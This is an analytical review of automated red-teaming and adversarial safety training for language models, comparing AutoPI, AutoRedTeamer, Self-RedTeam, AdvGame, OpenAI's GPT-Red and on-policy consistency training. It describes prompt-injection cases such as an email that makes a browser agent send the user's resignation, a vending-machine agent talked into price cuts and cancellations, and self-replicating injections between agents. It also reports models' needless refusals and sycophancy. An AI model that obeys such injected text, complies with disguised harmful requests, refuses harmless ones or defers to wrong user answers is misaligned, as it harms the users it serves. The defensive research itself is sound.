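The AutoPI results show that an attacker can have a higher success rate but narrower coverage. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, in 949 AgentDojo scenarios. The same model wrote AutoPI's attacks, so the prompts were on-policy, though nobody trained it on the results. AutoPI's full search covered 31 techniques. Another attacker, trained with reinforcement learning, broke about twice as many scenarios but covered only 21 techniques, and more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority.

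The benchmark's own static attack covered five techniques, but it was a single template, tried once per scenario. The gap between 5 and 31 is therefore weak evidence about static datasets. This measure also favors AutoPI, which writes one attack for every entry on a finer version of the same list. When Damianakis and Psounis compared equal numbers of successful attacks, AutoPI's lead over the best rival shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On embedding distance, which doesn't use the list, that rival matched AutoPI with one encoder and scored higher with another.

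A list of tactics also omits any that nobody has named yet, so a new kind of attack may get the wrong label or none.

These measures can give different results for the same prompt. Suppose the static dataset contains only a plain English request for a forged doctor's note. The table shows how each measure would probably classify four other versions of that request.

| Found version | Word overlap | Distance to nearest prompt | List of tactics |
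|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for the main words | New | Old | Old |
| Nearly the same words, in the past tense | Old | Old | New, if listed |
| The same words after a long irrelevant opening | New | New | Old |
| A translation | New | Depends on the encoder | New |

The past-tense version is the most troubling case because it counts as old by both automatic measures, yet Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this small change got harmful answers from models that refused the original requests. A developer who discarded found prompts for being too close to the dataset would lose it.

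**Training on the static set first** is the most direct test, because it measures what the dataset does to the model instead of what its prompts look like. It has four steps:

1. Train the model on the static dataset.
2. Check that it now resists the dataset's own prompts over repeated tries and still answers harmless ones.
3. Have the trained model write a fixed number of attacks and answer them.
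4. Confirm the failures by one of the methods above and count them.

The remaining failures are ones that the static data did not prevent, however familiar they look. The check in step 2 matters because an undertrained model would still have failures that the dataset could have prevented, while a model that refused everything would have none to find. Step 3 needs new attacks as well as a replay of those found before training, because a replay shows only which earlier attacks no longer work after training on the static data, not whether the trained model has other weaknesses.

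*GPT-Red* reports that OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so the tests could no longer distinguish between them. It also reports that OpenAI's previous models were highly vulnerable to the attacker the company trained. This also suggests that searching finds failures that fixed tests miss. But passing a test is not the same as training on its prompts, and the two findings may not refer to the same models.

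### Comparisons with fixed material

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared generated prompts with AIR-Bench, a fixed, human-curated set of prompts covering 314 risk categories based on government regulations and company policies. AutoRedTeamer received only the category names. For each one, a model listed ways the harm might occur and wrote test prompts. It then chose disguises for them from a library, using a record of what had worked before, and rewrote or replaced prompts that failed.

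The generated prompts succeeded more often than AIR-Bench's across 43 broader groups of categories. On Llama-3-8B, their attack success rate was 90%, compared with 21% for AIR-Bench's fixed prompts. The same evaluator scored both sets, so a difference in judges cannot explain the gap.

Much of the gap probably arose because AutoRedTeamer kept revising its prompts against the target, while AIR-Bench's prompts were fixed. AutoRedTeamer's success rate rose with each round. But revising until the judge flags something also gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues warn that their system may overfit to one model's weaknesses or to the evaluation.

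The evidence that AutoRedTeamer's prompts are new is weaker than the evidence that they succeed. It consists of a plot of prompt vectors for three of the 43 groups. In the plot, AutoRedTeamer's successful prompts spread about as widely as the human-written ones and lay closer to them than the prompts from PAIR, an earlier automated attacker, did. This supports the paper's claim to match the variety of human-written prompts, but closeness to those fixed prompts is evidence against the generated ones being new. The generated prompts also could not reveal a risk category missing from the list.

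StepSafe compares two versions of its training data. Gu and colleagues started with recorded agent trajectories from two existing collections and looked for gaps. Of the 512 unsafe examples they added, 328 targeted kinds of errors the monitor was making, and 184 targeted categories with too few examples. The share of reporting faults, in which an agent misstates or omits something important, rose 7.9 times. Faults in tracking the current state rose 3.6 times, and violations caused by the agent's stored memory rose 2.7 times.

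A category's share can rise even if the added examples contain no new kind of failure. If 1,000 unsafe trajectories included four reporting faults and 512 added ones included another 44, their share would rise from 0.4% to 3.2%, or about 7.9 times, even if all 44 were variations on the original four. The researchers also had this category on their list from the start and asked a model to write examples for it. Two other categories on the list, environmental harm and faulty governing policies, remained almost empty.

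The trajectories also came from a model writing to a specification, so they don't show that a working agent would make the same mistakes. Training results are better evidence that the trajectories added something. When they were included in its training data, the monitor missed fewer violations and interrupted fewer safe tasks on benchmarks that contained none of them. But the version trained without them had less data, so some of the improvement may have come simply from having more data.

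## Training an attacker and a defender together

In the searches described so far, the target stayed fixed or changed only between rounds. Developers can also train an attacker and a defender at the same time, so that each new attack is tried against the current defender. In Self-RedTeam, the self-play method of Liu and colleagues, one model takes both roles. OpenAI has trained separate attacker and defender models on a much larger scale, and used the resulting attacker, GPT-Red, to help train GPT-5.6.

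### One step of self-play

Each step of Self-RedTeam's training has six parts:

1. A program draws a plain request, called the seed, from 26,000 WildJailbreak prompts. Half are harmful, such as a request for the forged doctor's note, and half are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
2. The model gets the seed along with instructions to act as the attacker. It writes out some reasoning and then a disguised version of the request, such as the film-prop version.
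3. The same model gets the disguised request along with instructions to act as the defender. Its input doesn't include the attacker's reasoning. It writes reasoning of its own and then an answer.
4. WildGuard labels the disguised request and the answer.
5. A formula turns these labels into a reward for each role.
6. Training updates the weights, which both roles share, so that each role becomes more likely to write text that earned a high reward.

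The table shows the defender's rewards if each part of the formula is worth one point. The attacker gets the opposite of the total.

| Disguised request | Answer | For harmlessness | For refusing correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe help, such as advice on asking for leave | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | The forged note | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | A helpful answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
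| Harmless | A refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker scores higher when the defender refuses a harmless request than when it answers one, so it searches for needless refusals as well as harmful answers. The attacker also gets a bonus for preserving whether a seed is harmful or harmless, and both roles get one for following the required format. When a request is harmful, safe help scores lower than a refusal, so the formula discourages safe completions.

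Before the update, training subtracts from each reward a penalty for drifting from the original model. It then rescales the results separately for the attacker and the defender, subtracting each role's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Liu and colleagues found the separate rescaling particularly important. This is probably because the defender wins most exchanges late in training, so an attack that works slightly better than the others would otherwise be treated as another failure.

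Playing only this game made the models worse at ordinary conversation. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, saw its win rate against GPT-4o's answers in an automatic comparison fall from 33% to 21%. The main version of the method therefore mixes in supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 ordinary prompts, with answers the model wrote before training. This raised the win rate to 35%.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

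Liu and colleagues justify self-play with a theorem about a simplified version of the game. The attacker A picks a prompt x, the defender D picks an answer y, and a judge gives the pair a reward r(x, y). The reward is −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. The attacker tries to make the average reward small and the defender tries to make it large:

min over A, max over D, of E[r(x, y)]

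A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player could do better by changing only its own policy. According to Theorem 1, a defender at equilibrium gives a safe answer to every possible prompt.

To prove this, suppose that the defender answers some prompt unsafely at equilibrium. An attacker that sent only this prompt would bring the reward down to −1, and the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the reward at equilibrium is −1. But the defender could raise it to at least 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is at equilibrium.

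In practice, training doesn't reach this equilibrium. After self-play, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still gave harmful answers to 37% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests. The theorem also assumes an attacker that can send any prompt. Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites seed prompts and is penalized for drifting from the original model, so even a perfect result would cover only the prompts that such an attacker can write.

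The proof treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed, but language models sample their answers. With sampling, the same argument guarantees only that the average reward for each prompt isn't negative. A defender could give a harmful answer one time in 20, as long as the average reward for the other 19 answers was about 0.05 or more.

Another assumption is that a refusal always scores zero. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) shows that a defender that refuses everything can then be at equilibrium too. This happens if the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer scores higher than a refusal, because the defender gains nothing by answering and the attacker can't push the reward below zero. This defender and an ideal one that refuses only when it should and helps with everything else both satisfy Theorem 1, so reaching an equilibrium would not show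 that the model is useful.

The actual training game makes constant refusal less rewarding, because half of the seeds are harmless and refusing them loses points. But it also breaks a step in the proof. With one point for each part of the formula, a harmful answer to a request that WildGuard labels harmless scores −1 + 1 = 0, the same as a refusal. The proof depends on unsafe answers scoring lower than refusals, so it doesn't cover disguised harmful requests that WildGuard mislabels as harmless.

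In the theorem, "safe" means that the judge scores the answer as safe, so the defender can keep producing a convincing forged note at equilibrium if WildGuard labels it harmless.

### Whether the attacks are new

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a defender whose weights stayed fixed, to test whether a changing defender leads to more varied attacks. Self-play produced attacks that were more diverse than those from the fixed-defender setup, as measured using sentence embeddings. The difference was 17.8% in the conference version of the paper and 21.8% in an earlier version.

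GPT-4o then classified about 250 attacks from each method by dominant tactic, using the 35 tactics named in *WildTeaming at Scale*. The attacker facing a fixed defender embedded the request in a detailed story or setting in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, the most common tactics were describing the request in milder terms (29.8%), adding a setting (27.6%) and implying the harm without stating it (24.4%).

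The researchers summarise such a distribution as an effective number of tactics, 2^H, where H is the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and pᵢ is the share of attacks that use tactic i. Four tactics used equally often would give 4. Self-play scored 4.6 and the attacker facing a fixed defender scored 1.9.

The attacker with the fixed defender also stopped following its seeds and repeatedly wrote about disinformation campaigns, whatever the seed was about. The share of its rewrites that matched their seeds in being harmful or harmless fell to about 50%. An attacker that turned every seed into a harmful request would get the same score, since half of the seeds were harmless. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained similarly kept asking about invisibility.

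These results show that training the defender alongside the attacker keeps the attacker from narrowing down to one trick. They don't show that self-play finds prompts missing from a static dataset, because the comparison is with another trained attacker. Self-play also depends on static data for its topics, since every attack starts from a WildJailbreak seed. Classifying attacks by a published list of 35 tactics could not reveal a new tactic either. The attacks that GPT-4o classified made substantial use of about five tactics, while the human jailbreaks that WildTeaming collected used all 35.

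On an embedding measure of diversity, the model scored 0.832 before training and 0.863 after the main version of self-play, an increase of 3.7%. This is further evidence that most of the 17.8% advantage probably reflects variety that the other attacker lost during training.

Liu and colleagues offer perplexity as further evidence of novelty. It measures how much a text surprises a model, in the sense of how little probability the model gives to each token:

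perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens))

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The original model's perplexity was 24.74 on attacks from the main version of self-play and 8.62 on the comparison attacks. The paper's main text attributes the lower figure to the attacker with the fixed defender, but the appendix attributes it to the untrained model.

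If the appendix is right, the gap mainly shows that training moved the attacker away from where it started, as successful training normally does. Strange wording can also raise perplexity without making an attack more useful. In one published example, the trained attacker changed a question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge to ask which cryptic prophecy had set off the Cambodian civil war.

A direct test of whether self-play finds new attacks would compare its attacks with the disguised harmful prompts already in WildJailbreak, or count how many still work on a model trained on those prompts. The variety scores and perplexity figures do not test this directly.

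### Self-play against training on fixed prompts

For transfer, Liu and colleagues do have a static baseline, in which they trained the same models with reinforcement learning on fixed prompts, using only the defender's role. Both methods train on the model's own answers, so the comparison isolates the effect of the prompts better than most do. The table gives attack success rates for the versions with auxiliary fine-tuning. DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a collection of users' jailbreaks that tell a model to act as a character without restrictions.

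| Starting model | WildJailbreak, fixed prompts | WildJailbreak, self-play | DAN, fixed prompts | DAN, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 23.0% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 43.2% | 24.0% | 45.2% | 39.6% |

Self-play did better on WildJailbreak for every model, but on DAN it did better only for the Llama model with its refusals removed before training. On HarmBench's stored jailbreaks, the two methods scored within two points of each other for Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and the ordinary Llama. So self-play's clearest gains were on disguised versions of WildJailbreak requests, which its attacker also writes.

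The static baseline was also at a disadvantage because it apparently trained only on plain requests. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers used WildJailbreak's plain requests as seeds and kept its disguised ones for testing. The experiment therefore compares training with and without disguised requests, as well as training on adaptive and fixed prompts.

A fairer static baseline would include WildJailbreak's disguised prompts in training. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that training another model on the full dataset cut attack success on similar prompts to 1.7%. A good static dataset might therefore beat self-play on this test, though the result may not carry over to Qwen or Llama.

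The amount of training differed too. Liu and colleagues report that self-play adds 50% more training samples and takes 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed prompts, without needing more GPU memory. Llama-3.1-8B took 2 hours 43 minutes to train with self-play, compared with 1 hour 51 minutes on fixed prompts. With auxiliary fine-tuning, the two methods took about the same time on Llama, and self-play took about 15% longer on Qwen2.5-7B.

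Self-play's advantage was often larger without the auxiliary fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-7B, attack success on WildJailbreak was 31.8% after self-play and 59.4% after training on fixed prompts. On DAN, the rates were 5.8% and 12.4%. To get this result, a developer would have to accept the model's weaker conversational ability. Llama was again an exception, with attack success on DAN of 24.6% after self-play alone and 19.7% after training on fixed prompts.

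Over-refusal rose only slightly on most models. With auxiliary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B answered 97.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless lookalikes after self-play and 99.2% after training on fixed prompts. The Llama model with refusals removed answered 80.6% and 89.4%, so part of its large safety gain came with more needless refusals. After self-play without auxiliary fine-tuning, the Llama model answered 92% of the lookalikes with hidden reasoning but only 47% without it, while Qwen2.5-7B answered about 95% either way.

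Other kinds of safety training gave mixed results compared with self-play. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations instead of its prompts, cut the DAN success rate on Llama-3.1-8B to 1%, but the model then answered only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless questions. Circuit breakers, which disrupt the activations that lead to harmful text, cut the DAN success rate on the same model to 5%, and the model still answered 93.6% of those questions. With the main version of self-play, the DAN success rate was 21.3%. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, circuit breakers had almost no effect, while self-play worked without changes to its settings.

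Liu and colleagues also tested their models against attackers that adapt to the target. PAIR uses a language model to revise a prompt based on the target's replies, AutoDAN evolves prompts by mutating and recombining them, and X-Teaming spreads a harmful request over several turns. These tests compared the self-play models only with the original models, so they don't show whether self-play protects better than training on fixed prompts.

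With X-Teaming, attack success fell from 76% to 42% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 88% to 62% on Qwen2.5-3B, from 76% to 66% on Qwen2.5-14B and from 88% to 80% on Qwen2.5-7B. The drop on Qwen2.5-7B amounts to only four of the 50 harmful requests tested. The Llama result is more impressive, since the self-play attacks all had a single turn and X-Teaming attacks run over several.

Two other groups have retested the published Qwen models. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that self-play reduced PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 45.0% to 37.2%, a smaller improvement than Liu and colleagues had reported. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B with the published code, which reduced PAIR's success rate from 42.5% to 23.7%. The table compares three groups' attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B before and after self-play.

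| Tested by | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% → 41.1% | 36.3% → 36.3% |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7% → 72.6% | 61.3% → 42.3% |

The starting rates differ even though the original model is the same, so part of the disagreement comes from judges and test settings. Self-play improved safety on WildJailbreak in all three cases, but the gain ranged from 17 to 38 points.

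### The cost of sharing one set of weights

A single model for both roles saves memory, but the roles can interfere. La Malfa and colleagues write the combined update for one exchange as

r × (∇ log π(y | x) − ∇ log π(x))

where ∇ marks the direction in which to change the weights. If the defender resists, r is positive, and the update makes the answer y more likely and the attack x less likely. If the attack succeeds, r is negative and both effects reverse. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes collide because they act on the same weights, which leaves both the attacker and the defender weaker.

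The formula alone doesn't prove this, because an attacker with its own weights would also learn to avoid attacks that fail. The formula also leaves out the separate instructions for each role, which let one model behave differently in each. Interference becomes a problem if learning to refuse as a defender also makes the model refuse as an attacker.

Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused to write 25% of the attacks during self-play, compared with about 0.1% or less for the Qwen models. Removing Llama's refusals before training reduced the rate to 7%. They also compared two saved versions of this altered Llama, only one of which refused to write attacks. As a defender, the version that refused gave fewer harmful answers to WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests (26.2% against 33.2%), but it also answered fewer of the harmless requests that resemble them (80.8% against 84.4%).

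To separate the roles without training two full models, La Malfa and colleagues froze the original model and trained two small sets of extra weights, called LoRA adapters, one for each role. The resulting attackers were stronger than Self-RedTeam's. On 100 harmful requests sent to the original Qwen models, the attacker with its own adapter succeeded 35% of the time on the 3B model and 24% on the 7B model, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam.

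Stronger attackers did not reliably produce safer defenders. With separate adapters, attack success on WildJailbreak was much lower than with Self-RedTeam for the 3B model (72.1% against 88.5%) but slightly higher for the 7B (75.6% against 72.6%) and 14B (70.6% against 66.1%) models. The adapters have far fewer trainable weights than the full model, which may limit what the defender can learn from better attacks.

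Self-play can also stop covering old attacks, because it trains on each new batch without returning to earlier ones. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also uses one model for both roles but keeps a pool of past exchanges. It chooses which to replay with an upper confidence bound, a rule that favours cases that are difficult for the model or that it has rarely seen.

Another objection to sharing weights is that the finished chatbot can still write attacks if someone gives it the attacker's instructions. Paulus and colleagues argue that such a model is unsafe by definition. Liu and colleagues consider the risk small and suggest keeping the instructions private and adding a separate safety classifier.

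### AdvGame's separate attacker and defender

AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, trains two full models and drops the rule that the attacker's reward is the opposite of the defender's. Under that rule, an attacker can earn a high reward by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting the defender to comply with harmful requests and to deflect harmless ones. The judge picks the better of two answers because language models are usually more reliable at comparing answers than at scoring each one.

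Like Self-RedTeam, AdvGame starts from WildJailbreak's plain requests. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, including rates for versions of the method with one part changed.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame, attacker never learns to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
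| AdvGame, judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame, strictly on-policy sampling | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

In the version of AdvGame most relevant to the case for adaptive attacks, the attacker learned only to write in the right format and never got better at attacking. Training against it still gave nearly all of the full method's improvement on HarmBench, 87% of it on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. Most of the benefit therefore came from the rest of the method, including fresh disguises and the comparing judge, although training the attacker also helped. A fixed dataset of disguises from the same attacker might achieve much of this, but AdvGame doesn't test one.

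Strictly on-policy sampling, in which the current weights write every prompt and answer, gave the worst results of the AdvGame versions. The standard version samples from a moving average of past weights:

new average = 0.95 × old average + 0.05 × current weights

On average, the weights in this mixture are about 20 updates old. Paulus and colleagues suggest that sampling from the latest weights makes a model overfit to recent changes and destabilises training. The result applies to one training method, direct preference optimisation, which can use slightly old samples without difficulty. Still, it is evidence against assuming that the most recent samples are always best.

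AdvGame also did better than Self-RedTeam against PAIR, an attack that adapts to the finished model. PAIR succeeded on 7.2% of HarmBench requests with AdvGame's Qwen model and on 37.2% with Self-RedTeam's. AdvGame had no advantage against GCG, another adaptive attack, which optimises strings of characters that people can't read. GCG succeeded on 25.3% of requests with AdvGame's model and on 23.4% with Self-RedTeam's. AdvGame's attacker writes only natural language, so the defender never trained on such strings.

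On Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the share of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that the model answered also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%. With Self-RedTeam, the share was 72.8%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained with AdvGame still answered 94.4% of these harmless prompts.

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in many ways, so its lead doesn't show that separate weights are better. One version of AdvGame is closer to a fair test because it uses scores instead of comparisons, and differs from Self-RedTeam mainly in its separate models and its rewards. On Qwen2.5-7B, this version allowed 14.9% of attacks on HarmBench, 22.3% on WildJailbreak and 31.7% on DAN. It did much better than Self-RedTeam only on WildJailbreak.

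### OpenAI's trained attackers

OpenAI has trained attackers mainly to find prompt injections. Its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, includes an agent that reads web pages, clicks and types for the user, which exposes it to indirect injections. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to look for such injections.

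While reasoning about an attack, this attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns everything the agent did, including its private reasoning. The attacker can then revise the draft several times before submitting it. Outside attackers can't read the agent's private reasoning, so this access should help the company's attacker find weaknesses first.

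One of its attacks was an email with instructions to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation instead. OpenAI reports that the attacker also found strategies absent from its human red-teaming campaign and outside reports, but doesn't say how many were new or how it compared them. The company trained a new version of the browser agent on the attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

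GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, trains against many defenders at once, so an attack that works on most of them earns more reward than one that exploits a peculiarity of a single defender. OpenAI built a large set of training scenarios. Each specifies what counts as a successful attack and what GPT-Red can control, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool. The defenders earn reward both for resisting the attack and for finishing their original task, so they can't maximize their reward by refusing to do anything. According to *GPT-Red*, training the attacker used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs.

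OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios and goals that were not in its training. It found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, while human testers succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios. The gap may partly reflect effort, since an automated attacker can try many more variations than a person. But GPT-Red's special training also seems to have mattered. On ten tests of stealing data from a coding agent, it succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 instructed to attack, and used fewer tokens.

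GPT-Red also succeeded against a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy of the agent, GPT-Red attacked the live one. It got the price of an expensive item cut to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancelled another customer's order.

An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of direct injection that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", after the reasoning that models write before they answer. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes a later discovery, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In simulations, agents copied an injected instruction into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it, much as a computer worm spreads. OpenAI saw no effects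 outside the simulations and plans to train future models against such copying.

These are the strongest examples so far of a trained attacker finding something people had missed, especially because both findings are types of attack, not just new wordings. They are weaker evidence about what static datasets miss, because OpenAI hasn't published the safety data its models had already trained on, and outsiders can't check whether those data contained anything similar.

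After finishing GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write injections for training GPT-5.6, though these were not on-policy prompts in the strict sense. Earlier versions of the attacker had helped to train each production model since GPT-5.3, so across releases this resembles collecting failures in rounds, with a much stronger attacker. Because the attacker is kept separate, customers never get a model with its skills.

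GPT-5.6 Sol, the resulting model, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, it fails one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI also reports that general abilities and over-refusal did not get worse.

A failure rate of 0.05% is one in 2,000 attempts, so an attacker who can try thousands of times may still get through. The figure is also an average, and some types of attack may work more often. For Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks, *GPT-Red* gives only an upper limit of 10%.

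More importantly, the 0.05% measures resistance to the attacker whose prompts GPT-5.6 trained on. The target that Diao and colleagues trained in rounds also resisted earlier attackers well, but usually failed against the newest one. GPT-Red is a much more capable attacker, and OpenAI tested it in scenarios held out from training, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the drop in failures. A harder test would be to train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 Sol and then measure the failure rate again.

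## Training on the model's own answers to fixed prompts

Since 2025, several studies of safety training have kept the prompts fixed and compared training on answers written in advance with training on answers the model writes as it trains. These studies add no new attacks, so any gains they find help show how much of self-play's benefit could come from the answers alone.

### How one mistake leads to the next

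A model that copies stored refusals gets no practice at recovering from a bad start, such as the letterhead of the forged doctor's note. Researchers in robotics and game-playing met this problem much earlier. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied a learner that copies an expert over a task of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Suppose the learner chooses wrongly in a share ε of the states that the expert visits. Its total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

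T²ε

The square appears because an early mistake can take the learner somewhere the expert never went, where it may get every remaining step wrong. If the learner has the same error rate ε on the states that it reaches itself, the excess is at most

uTε

where u is the most that one wrong choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With 200 steps, an error rate of one in 1,000 and u = 3, the first limit is 40 and the second is 0.6.

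To lower the error rate in the states the learner itself reached, the researchers let the learner act, asked the expert what it would have done in each state, and retrained on everything collected so far. In a racing game, the learner kept falling off the track even after training on more of the expert's laps, but it stopped falling after 15 rounds of this method.

The second limit is better only if the expert can give advice in any state the learner reaches, the learner can follow that advice accurately, and mistakes are easy to correct. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the second limit is no better than the first.

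For a language model, each step is a token and the expert is a teacher model that can grade any unfinished answer. The theorem covers prompts from the same source as the training prompts, so it doesn't predict that a model will resist a new kind of attack. Resistance could still plausibly transfer, because many different ways of disguising a harmful request may lead a model to start its answer with the same few words. A model that has learned to recover from that opening could resist all of those disguises.

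### Consistency training with fresh answers

Consistency training first used stored answers. Irpan and colleagues tested two forms of it. One trains the model to give a disguised prompt the same answer it gave the plain version, and the other trains it to have matching internal activations on the two prompts. For jailbreaks, they kept only the prompt pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. The prompts were therefore target-adaptive, meaning they were selected using each model's own responses, but they stayed fixed during training.

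Han and colleagues replaced the stored answers with fresh ones. Each step of their method, on-policy consistency training, has four parts:

1. The model receives the disguised request, such as the film-prop version of the forged note, and writes an answer.
2. The same model acts as the teacher. It receives the plain request, followed by the answer so far.
3. At each token, a program compares the probabilities that the two assign to the next token.
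4. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The comparison uses the reverse KL divergence. If p is the model's probability for a token v and q is the teacher's, the loss at one position is

Σ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)]

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The model's own probabilities do the weighting, so the loss is largest where the model strongly favours a token that the teacher would avoid.

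For example, suppose the model has only two options at each point in an answer, to comply with the request or to decline. The table gives the loss at two such points, using natural logarithms.

| Point in the answer | Model's chance of going along | Teacher's chance of going along | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 80% | 10% | 1.36 |
| After the clinic's letterhead | 95% | 60% | 0.33 |

Training on the model's own answer corrects it at both points, while training on a stored refusal would never have reached the second. But the correction at the second point is weaker, because the teacher also has the letterhead in its context and tends to continue from it.

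### The test against a trained attacker

Han and colleagues took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, trained on 100 of them and held out the rest. Each request came with one fixed role-play jailbreak. If too few of the jailbreaks worked on the original model, the researchers generated replacements until more than 90% of the training requests had a working jailbreak.

They then attacked each finished model in two ways. First, they sent it the fixed jailbreaks for the held-out requests. Second, they trained a separate attacker, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, against it on 15 of the held-out requests. They then ran the attacker on 83 other held-out requests, with eight sessions per request and up to five attempts per session. The table gives the share of requests for which an attack succeeded.

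| Model | Attack | Original model | Stored answers | Fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Fixed | 31.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed | 37.8% | 4.1% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Fixed | 36.2% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Trained attacker | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained attacker | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Trained attacker | 94% | 0% | 0% |

The two kinds of training defended about equally well against the fixed attacks, but not against the trained attacker. On the smaller Qwen model, the trained attacker succeeded on 14 requests after one kind of training and none after the other. On the larger Qwen model, the counts were 10 and 1, respectively.

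All of the paper's figures favour fresh answers, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about how often stored answers failed. The appendix figures, which are used in the table, average 9.6%. The main text gives an average of about 5%, and the abstract gives a defence rate of 87%, which implies that 13% of requests were broken.

Training gpt-oss-20b on stored answers lowered its score on a set of maths problems from 90.6% to 6.8%, while training on fresh answers lowered it only to 88.4%. A model that can no longer do maths may also be unable to write a useful harmful answer, so the perfect record of the model trained on stored answers against the attacker is weak evidence that it is safe. Training on fresh answers also lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a set of graduate-level science questions, from 57.1% to 37.9%, though training on stored answers lowered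 it further, to 16.7%.

The two methods also differed in ways other than the source of the answers. For Qwen3-4B, the on-policy method sampled eight answers per prompt and went through the prompts 18 times, while the baseline went through one stored answer per prompt five times. The on-policy method learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of from one sampled answer. Across the three models, training took about 16 hours with the on-policy method and about 20 minutes with the baseline.

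The near-zero success rates also depend on the attacker. It started from example jailbreaks that were written for the training requests and that both defenders had already learned to resist, and it mostly varied role-play scenarios. This doesn't obviously favour either defender, but an attacker that started from an unrelated style of jailbreak might have succeeded on more requests against both.

The same method reduced sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, three models accepted it 15.4% of the time on average before training, 11.2% after training on stored answers and 8.1% after training on fresh ones.

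### Teachers that see a safety instruction

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* introduces OPSA, which uses a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. The teacher sees the same prompt as the model being trained, plus an instruction that encourages refusal if the prompt is harmful and a helpful answer if it is harmless. Unlike on-policy consistency training, OPSA doesn't need a plain version of each disguised prompt.

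Comparison with the main baseline, ThinkSafe, isolates the effect of fresh answers better than most comparisons do. ThinkSafe also uses the model as its own teacher, but the model writes its answers only once, with a refusal instruction in its prompt. A classifier removes the unsafe answers, and the model is then trained to reproduce the rest. Both methods drew their prompts from SafeChain, an existing safety dataset.

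The table compares them on five small reasoning models. The first two columns are averages over fixed tests. The last two are average success rates for PAIR and for prefilling, an attack that forces the answer to begin with words that agree to the request. In each cell, ThinkSafe's result comes first.

| Model | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | Prefilling | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
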